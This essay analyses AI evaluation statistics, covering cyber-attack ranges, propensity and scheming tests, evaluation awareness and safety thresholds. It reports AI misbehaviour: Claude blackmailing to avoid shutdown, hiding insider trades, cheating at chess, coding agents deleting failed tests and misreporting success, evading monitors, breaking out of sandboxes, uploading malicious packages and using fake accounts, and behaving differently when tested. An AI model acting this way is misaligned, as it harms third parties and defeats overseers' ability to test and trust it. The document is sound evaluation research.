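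pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success. For attacks on the simulated company network, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 71% for the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview and 97% for the newer one.

But attempts are often not independent. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of success per attempt against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but after 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target it has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, not the 87% it would have if the attempts were independent. More attempts would never raise this above 50%.

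Bradley Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in "Large Language Monkeys" (2024). An open model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. If it had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them. But an agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better than the formula predicts.

The relevant number of attempts, k, depends on the threat. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program can run the model thousands of times, limited mainly by money, and a simple check may show which attempt worked. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per attempt, so 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

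A chatbot could write 100 bioweapon plans for an amateur in an afternoon, but the amateur may be unable to tell which one would work, and trying a plan takes materials and months of work. The relevant number of attempts, k, is therefore probably close to one. A model that produces a correct plan once in a thousand attempts would then give the amateur very little help, although the same success rate could be useful to someone testing attacks on software.

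A defended network falls somewhere in between, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each failed attempt leads to discovery with probability q, and discovery ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

P(success before discovery) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

An attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 17% chance of succeeding before being caught if one failure in ten leads to discovery, and a 4% chance if half do. If nobody is watching, a patient attacker will eventually succeed. An attacker caught by one company can also move on to another.

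### What Zero Energy showed

AISI has moved away from testing models' cyber skills with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which players exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face. The institute began building more realistic tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry it out over many steps.

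Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, the range with the weakly defended company network. Those failures weren't strong evidence that models couldn't attack a company, because testers might have missed a better method. Claude Mythos Preview then finished the range, which showed that a model could attack that network. But AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

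The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the next test, Zero Energy, was meant to check whether models can find and exploit a way into a company network when no route in has been deliberately planted. Constantin reports that the institute built the test with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

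A success is more impressive because the designers planted no route for the models to follow. AISI says both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network on all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The model can therefore break into this network reliably, but its success rate on other hardened networks could be much lower. The median run took 15.4 hours, and the five hours reported in many headlines was the fastest. Thesis9 also corrects the claim that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months, since people spent those months designing, building and securing the network, not attacking it.

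A model's failure against some targets doesn't establish a general limit on what it can do. Irregular, a security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later found that the same model broke into a hardened network on every completed run of its Zero Energy test. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular may have used a higher standard for "fully hardened" and AISI's test gave the model some advantages. But Irregular's finding covered only the targets it had tried, so it didn't show that hardened networks in general were safe from the model.

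Sol's failures don't establish such a limit either. A model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

### Defenders and the head start

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding, so the result can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage while people tried to stop them. An attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders a lot of time to notice it. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did better at attacking networks and finding flaws in software. The improvement that let Astra break into Zero Energy may not have made it much better at going unnoticed.

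The models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, because of a mistake in the setup. They had no login details, but their position was similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The chance of a complete attack from outside is roughly:

P(complete attack) = P(foothold) × P(takeover, given a foothold)

AISI's result is strong evidence about how often an attack on this network succeeds after the model has a foothold, but it provides little evidence about how often the model could gain one. If a model could gain a foothold in only 10% of attempts, it would complete only 10% of attacks even if it always succeeded afterwards. For a criminal who already has a stolen password or an accomplice inside the company, the success rate after gaining a foothold may be the one that matters.

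These advantages weaken the evidence from the Astra models' success but strengthen the evidence from Sol's failures, because Sol couldn't take over the network even with a head start and nobody trying to stop it. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the Astra results are "a floor, not a ceiling" for what those models can do. That is right for Zero Energy and similar conditions, but it doesn't mean the models would do at least as well against an active security team. The next version of the range will test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, so if a model fails to get in, testers can still see what it can do once inside.

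## Do tests of safe behaviour measure a stable disposition?

A model that can break into a company network may never do so unless asked. Developers therefore also test propensity, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on its work. These tests matter most when a model is so capable that its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable of serious harm.

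### How testers measure propensity

The simplest method is a refusal test. Testers send the model a list of harmful requests, and a person or an AI judge marks each reply. If the model complies with 20 of 1,000 requests, its refusal rate is 98%. The marking rules need care, because a model may give a warning and then supply the dangerous instructions, or agree to help and write something useless. The refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses 99% of blunt requests and 70% of requests disguised as fiction. Its overall rate is about 96% if one request in ten is disguised, and about 85% if half are.

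Scenario tests give the model a job and an opportunity to misbehave, and measure how often it does so. For example, testers may put an agent in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that has a deliberate weakness. The agent fails if it uses the weakness to reach files or login details it has no permission to use.

In an automated audit, one AI model (the auditor) plays the user, and often the tools and other people, while a second model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. The result is usually the share of conversations that score above some level. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method lets the auditor follow up on a suspicious answer, but it also makes the share depend partly on the auditor's skill.

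AISI used audit scenarios to test whether four Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, none did so unprompted. AISI separately measured whether a model would continue sabotage already under way, since a model that never starts sabotage might still carry it on.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests and adversarial audits, along with monitoring of models during training and use.

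### From a scenario to a disposition

To treat any of these rates as a fact about a model's character, evaluators have to assume that the behaviour reflects a lasting tendency, that the scenarios resemble real use, that they have interpreted the behaviour correctly, and that the model would act the same way outside a test.

Psychologists ran into the problem of lasting tendencies in the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the correlation between single tests was only about 0.2. Averaging over many tests helps a great deal. If any two tests correlate at ρ, the averages of two separate sets of k tests correlate at:

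kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, two sets of 20 tests would correlate at 0.83. A single dramatic scenario is therefore a poor guide to a model's general honesty, but 20 scenarios might be a good one if they vary in the ways that real use does. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks also suggests that a single test provides little evidence of how a model behaves in general.

A model that misbehaves only under particular conditions can also have a good average score. Misalignment means that a model doesn't reliably act as its developers intend, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from the context-dependent kind. The company concedes that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

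The meaning of a behaviour can be unclear even when everyone agrees on what the model did. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. This behaviour is dishonest but also obedient, so it might raise the model's score on a test of instruction-following.

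### One scenario, four explanations

In 2023 Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage an imaginary share portfolio. A manager told it that the company was doing badly and needed better results. Another employee then gave it an inside tip about a profitable trade. GPT-4 sometimes made the trade and then hid the reason from the manager. In one case it wrote in its reasoning, "I can't admit to acting on insider information".

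The obvious explanation is deception, with the model hiding the tip to avoid the consequences of telling the truth. But it might be playing a part in a familiar kind of story about a desperate trader, or it might be confused about whether the rules forbid the trade. It might also be obeying the prompt, treating the demand for profit as its most important instruction.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the scenario at a time:

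| Explanation | Change to the scenario | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Make clear that the manager would not mind | The model stops hiding the tip |
| Role-play | Keep the same choice and incentives but remove the dramatic story | The model misbehaves less |
| Confusion | State just before the trade that the rules forbid it | The model stops making the trade |
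| Obedience | Say that following the rules comes before profit | The model stops making the trade |

No single change can settle which explanation is right. A reminder of the rules could correct a confused model, but an obedient model could also use it to decide which instruction to follow. The model's written reasoning is evidence that it wasn't confused, at least when it wrote its report. It isn't evidence against role-play, because a novelist might give a dishonest trader the same line.

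An illegal trade made through a real brokerage account would be harmful even if the agent was role-playing or obeying instructions. But the explanation matters for predicting when the behaviour will happen again. A model that lies to avoid trouble might lie in any job where it can get into trouble, while one that is playing a desperate trader might lie only when its situation resembles the story.

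### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at AISI argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies of this kind rarely rule out such alternatives. They examined research on scheming, which they defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The first results with apes were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded the training sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a request for an orange. Nim might have learned only that signing more or less at random eventually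 brought a treat. After Terrace published these results, the field lost its funding.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In a well-known story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

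They also criticised missing control conditions and loose definitions. One study of AI models playing chess counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though the move might simply have been bad. They still accepted the study's claim that OpenAI's o3 often cheats, because o3 had tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

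Summerfield and colleagues also criticise studies that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down. If the model sometimes carries on working, the researchers may report that it resists being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert but is also told that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other.

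The comparison shows that inconsistent behaviour alone is weak evidence of a desire to survive. But the cases are less alike than Summerfield and colleagues suggest. People need shutdown orders to override other tasks, and a model that treats such an order as one preference among several has a safety problem even if it has no desire to survive.

Last, they criticise words such as "pretending" and "willing" for implying beliefs and desires. They compare a language model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The audience learns little from the performance about how the actor behaves at home. The analogy is weaker for AI agents, which may play a role while connected to real email accounts and computer networks.

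The critics wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. They did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models.

### What the testers replied

Much of the argument was about a test Anthropic had published two months earlier. In the test, Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional employee's emails, which showed that he planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

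The researchers had designed the scenario to produce behaviour like this. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*) that whenever the model found a harmless way out, the team closed it off. If the model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch said they had never told the model to blackmail anyone, and it could always have accepted being replaced. He defended the demonstration as a way to show people what the risks look like.

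Lynch's reply answers the charge that the model was literally just following orders, but it doesn't rule out that the model recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, replied to a different complaint. He said Anthropic had made it very clear that the study was a stress test and not normal usage, so researchers weren't necessarily to blame when others misread it.

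Others thought the critique was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, objected to being "lumped in" with weaker work. His team had told a model that refusing harmful requests could lead to retraining, and compared its behaviour with and without that information. AISI's researchers had themselves praised this control as strong. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but argued the field also needs quick exploratory work because AI changes so fast.

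The replies are persuasive about particular studies, and Summerfield and colleagues had acknowledged that their criticisms didn't apply to every study. But Lynch's description of closing off alternatives confirms one of their main points. Such a search can show that blackmail is possible, but the share of runs that end in blackmail doesn't measure how common it would be in normal use.

### Can it happen, or how often does it happen?

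One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour can occur. Apollo's researchers described their insider-trading result as an existence proof of this kind and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. An estimate of frequency also requires information about the situations the model meets:

rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w₁ is the share of real sessions that involve the first kind of situation, and p₁ is the chance that the model misbehaves in it. A scenario test estimates one p and usually provides no information about w. Suppose a model blackmails someone in half of all situations like Anthropic's, and one session in a million involves such a situation. A service with 10 million sessions a day would have five cases of blackmail a day. If the same model lies about its work in 0.1% of coding sessions, and a tenth of all sessions involve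 coding, the service would also have 1,000 such lies a day.

In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne argues that existence proofs identify threats worth worrying about, while frequencies help funders and researchers decide how much effort each threat deserves. He accepts that alarming demonstrations probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but worries that repeatedly overstating a risk will damage the field's credibility, and that poor measurements will make it hard to tell whether remedies are working.

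Evaluators can also look for misbehaviour in records of real use, where situations appear as often as they do in practice for the people and tasks covered. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitors in about 2% of them and severe misreporting of success in about another 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that the conversion was complete. The sessions came from a public dataset and the researchers' own organisation, so rates may differ for other users.

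Rates like these are hard to compare because they use different units. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that one group of unwanted actions had appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that about 2% of sessions contained at least one such action, if each session had 200 completions and the chance was independent for each.

The number of opportunities also matters. In 2026, AISI had several models attempt a hacking challenge with internet access and without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%.

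*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate search in which Anthropic examined 481 million of its own transcripts and found four incidents where Claude gained access to real outside systems. That is less than one in 100 million, but the first scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. In most of the others, Claude probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system.

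### How testers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, is common among leading models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that researchers also found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The easiest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. How often these remarks appear depends on how the model expresses itself. According to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

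Some researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Models do better than chance, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that this measures how well they classify someone else's conversation. It doesn't show that they can detect when they are being tested themselves.

Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results:

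| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses a broader measure. It reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider that possibility and then ignore it, so this figure doesn't conflict with the 43%.

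In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because even a score of 6 or more shows only that awareness influenced some choice, not whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse.

### What happens when awareness changes?

An experiment can answer that question better than a count of the remarks in which models suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. If the models had simply been behaving well because they were being tested, they would have done better in the tests than in real use.

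The two OpenAI researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, positive when the stated purpose was correct and negative when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. For example, a model that mistakes the test for a coding test may finish the code but overlook a warning that was the real point of the test.

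*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The experiment used a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

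This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because the added line reveals both that the task is a test and that the test is about behaviour. The post calls its findings very tentative, and the comparison used one task and took a couple of days. The same tester found that Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so its good results on obvious temptations may not carry over to less obvious ones.

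In 2025 Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by weakening patterns in its internal activity that were associated with recognising tests. Some of these changes made the model misbehave more often, though it did the most harmful things no more often than earlier models. This suggests that awareness had improved some of its test results. But altering a model's internal activity can also disrupt other things, so some of the extra misbehaviour may have had other causes.

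Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents from Anthropic's search, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, believing that this was part of the simulation, where such an attack would have been acceptable.

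AISI's incident is harder to interpret. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute said at the time that it did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. The fake accounts suggest deception, but the model might have created them as part of a game if it thought everyone involved was fictional.

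Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both sets of incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. This is some evidence that propensity tests can detect lasting tendencies. But both descriptions are broad enough to fit many kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic linked them to the incidents only after the incidents had happened.

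### Would more realistic tests solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but a model with harmful aims could defeat this by misbehaving only when it was sure that the situation was real. Even a perfectly realistic test could then fail to reveal those aims. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) suggests making real use look more like a test, so that such a model would never be sure.

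This could restrain a model that hides its aims from evaluators. It could also encourage the mistake that Mythos 5 made with PyPI, since a model that doubts whether its surroundings are real may be less careful. Anthropic instead asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. If training achieved this, evaluators could trust their results even when a model recognised every test, but they would still need a way to check that the training had worked.

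### What 3.1% means for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with those of other recent Claude models, its outputs also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

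The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance, even if Anthropic used only 100 scenarios. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because establishing a gap that small would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model. The test therefore shows a large improvement over Mythos 5 under these conditions, and no clear improvement over Opus 5.5.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the tests. Developers also learn which failures to look for. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a test in the new system card of whether the model publishes harmful content to public software libraries, as Mythos 5 had done with PyPI. A good result on that test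 might reflect better judgement in general or training against one known mistake.

Suspicion could have raised or lowered the 3.1% rate. Suppose the model suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios. If it never broke out in those, all of its failures came from the other 10%, and it broke out in 31% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. If it broke out only when it thought it was playing a game, its rate in that 10% was zero. Anthropic could narrow this range by reporting separate rates for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion. That comparison could still mislead, because an obvious weakness may make a model both more suspicious and more likely to break out.

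The model will probably exceed its permissions in fewer than 3.1% of real sessions, since most of them are unlikely to offer such an easy way out. For a company whose sandbox has similar weaknesses, however, 3.1% could be a reasonable first estimate of the risk per task. If the company ran 50 such tasks, each with an independent 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one breakout would be 79%.

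## How are the thresholds that trigger safeguards chosen?

A breakout rate of 3.1% may be tolerable in a coding assistant but far too high in a system that runs a power station. No test can settle where the limit belongs, so developers must choose it. They first name an outcome they want to prevent, then describe in words the ability that would make it much more likely (the capability threshold). Finally, they pick a test result to treat as a sign of that ability (the cut-off). People often call all of these "the threshold", but each step from one to the next can go wrong.

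### From an outcome to a test score

One fear is that a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon and cause mass death. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares OpenAI's capability threshold for this threat with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

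| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

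"Significant", "meaningful" and "severe" all need interpreting. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 matters because if each new model only had to be safe compared with the one before, small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic also uses a fixed year, 2023, in its higher biological threshold, which covers weapons that nobody has made before. A model meets that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would have needed with only the AI of 2023.

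The last step is choosing the cut-off. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times in its planning trial as acceptable. This cut-off could be wrong if good plans don't lead to successful attacks, or if the company misjudged how much extra help to attackers is tolerable. More trials would measure the uplift more precisely, but they wouldn't correct either mistake.

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the top cyber rating, "Critical", meant that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's "fully hardened" targets but took over AISI's hardened network, so its rating depends on how strong defences must be to count as hardened. AISI said its result supported "Critical", which OpenAI had already declined to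 rule out. The rating matters because the framework required safeguards for "High" models only before release, but required them for "Critical" models during development too.

### Why most tests could only rule danger out

Early tests for dangerous abilities mostly covered what was necessary but not sufficient for an attack. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses can't guide an amateur through making one. A low score on a multiple-choice test, which took little effort to run, was therefore reassuring if the testers had elicited the model's abilities well. A high score meant much less, because an attacker needs more than knowledge.

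Developers' main argument for safety was that their models failed tests of dangerous capabilities. Once models began to pass, developers could no longer make that argument, but the results did not prove that the models were dangerous. Two months after Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the capability threshold, so that a model can trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous.

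Developers also turned to less rigorous evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any important field, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

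### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and lawmakers have based thresholds on quite different quantities:

| Basis | Main assumption | Why it was convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human experts | Expert knowledge is what attackers lack | Experts can take the same test |
| Uplift to novices | The volunteers and their task resemble a real attack | It measures the change that AI makes |
| Speed of research | Developers can measure progress on a meaningful scale | Companies already collect the data |
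| Training computation | More computation means more ability | Developers know the figure before any test |

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This result is alarming if a lack of expertise stops most would-be attackers, but it matters less if the difficulty of laboratory work stops them.

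Uplift is closer to the real concern, but a cut-off stated as a ratio can be impossible to reach if the control group scores well. In Anthropic's trial the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the assisted group would have been an uplift of only 4 times, below the 5 times that the company associated with significant risk. If the control group had scored 40%, the largest possible uplift would have been 2.5 times, and every model would have stayed below the acceptable limit of 2.8. As better search tools raise control groups' scores, such a cut-off becomes harder to reach, regardless of what the model can do.

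The European Union's AI Act uses computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for the amount is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens puts it above. People can apply this rule without agreeing on what "dangerous" means, and a model can't evade it by deliberately underperforming on tests.

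Training computation is a reasonable basis for choosing which models to examine closely, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Developers keep learning to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation. The rule also misses the ability that models gain from computation at the time of use. The Act allows for some of this by letting the European Commission change the threshold or add models below it, and by letting a developer argue that its model shouldn't be covered.

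### What a cut-off says about the cost of mistakes

A developer can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real danger, or it can restrict a harmless model. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth applying when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Apply safeguards when the probability exceeds |
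|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% |

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, even if it is 98% sure that the model is harmless. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 2%. How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm depends on how people value lives against, for example, the work of biologists whose legitimate questions a filter blocks, and test data can't determine that.

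The same test result can also justify different decisions, depending on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. Suppose 90% of dangerous models would pass a certain test, and so would 20% of harmless ones. If a new model had a 5% chance of being dangerous and fails the test, the chance falls to about 0.7%, and a developer with a 1% limit can release it without extra safeguards. If the chance was 20%, it falls only to about 3%, and the developer should still add safeguards. A cut-off that was adequate for a weak model may therefore be too lenient for a more capable successor, which is more likely to be dangerous before testing, even if the test stays the same.

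Examiners in medicine and other professions face a similar choice when they set a pass mark. In a method that William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just fit to practise, and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances gives a provisional pass mark, which the examining body can raise if it worries more about licensing bad doctors than about failing good ones. This makes the value judgement a separate step that people can see and dispute. AI developers could copy that step. They would find it much harder to copy the panel's estimates, which draw on examiners' experience with borderline doctors, because nobody has knowingly encountered a borderline-dangerous model.

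Engineers deal with uncertainty by adding a margin. Aircraft structures, for example, generally have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Anthropic originally used a margin too, a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that its tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous. It dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A factor of 1.5 has a clear meaning for a wing because load and strength are measured in the same unit, but no such unit connects a virology score to the probability of an attack.

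### When has research become twice as fast?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most closely examined so far. *When AI builds itself* describes the company's fear that AI systems designing their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, could make it harder for people to keep control. Faster AI research could also make every other danger arrive sooner.

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines by several conditions:

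- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

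Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computation and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the company would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain (9 × 2).

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this is a much more demanding standard than doubling what researchers get done. In the example, if computation still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, at the usual threefold a year. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates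 that it would take 4 to 9 times as much at first, rising to perhaps 10 times as the easy ideas run out. These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, about 5 times as much labour would be enough in the example.

The choice of quantity therefore makes an enormous difference:

| Quantity | Speed-up at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
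| A researcher's total output, estimated from the code | Over 2 times |
| Staff's own view of their speed with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| Growth in benchmark performance since October 2025 | About 1.9 times |

The estimate of total output comes from METR researcher Kwa (2026), whose colleagues partly disagree with it. The estimate assumes that the newer code is as good and concise as the old. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. By that measure, a threshold based on staff opinion would have been crossed long ago, but staff who feel faster may still spend much of their time waiting for training runs.

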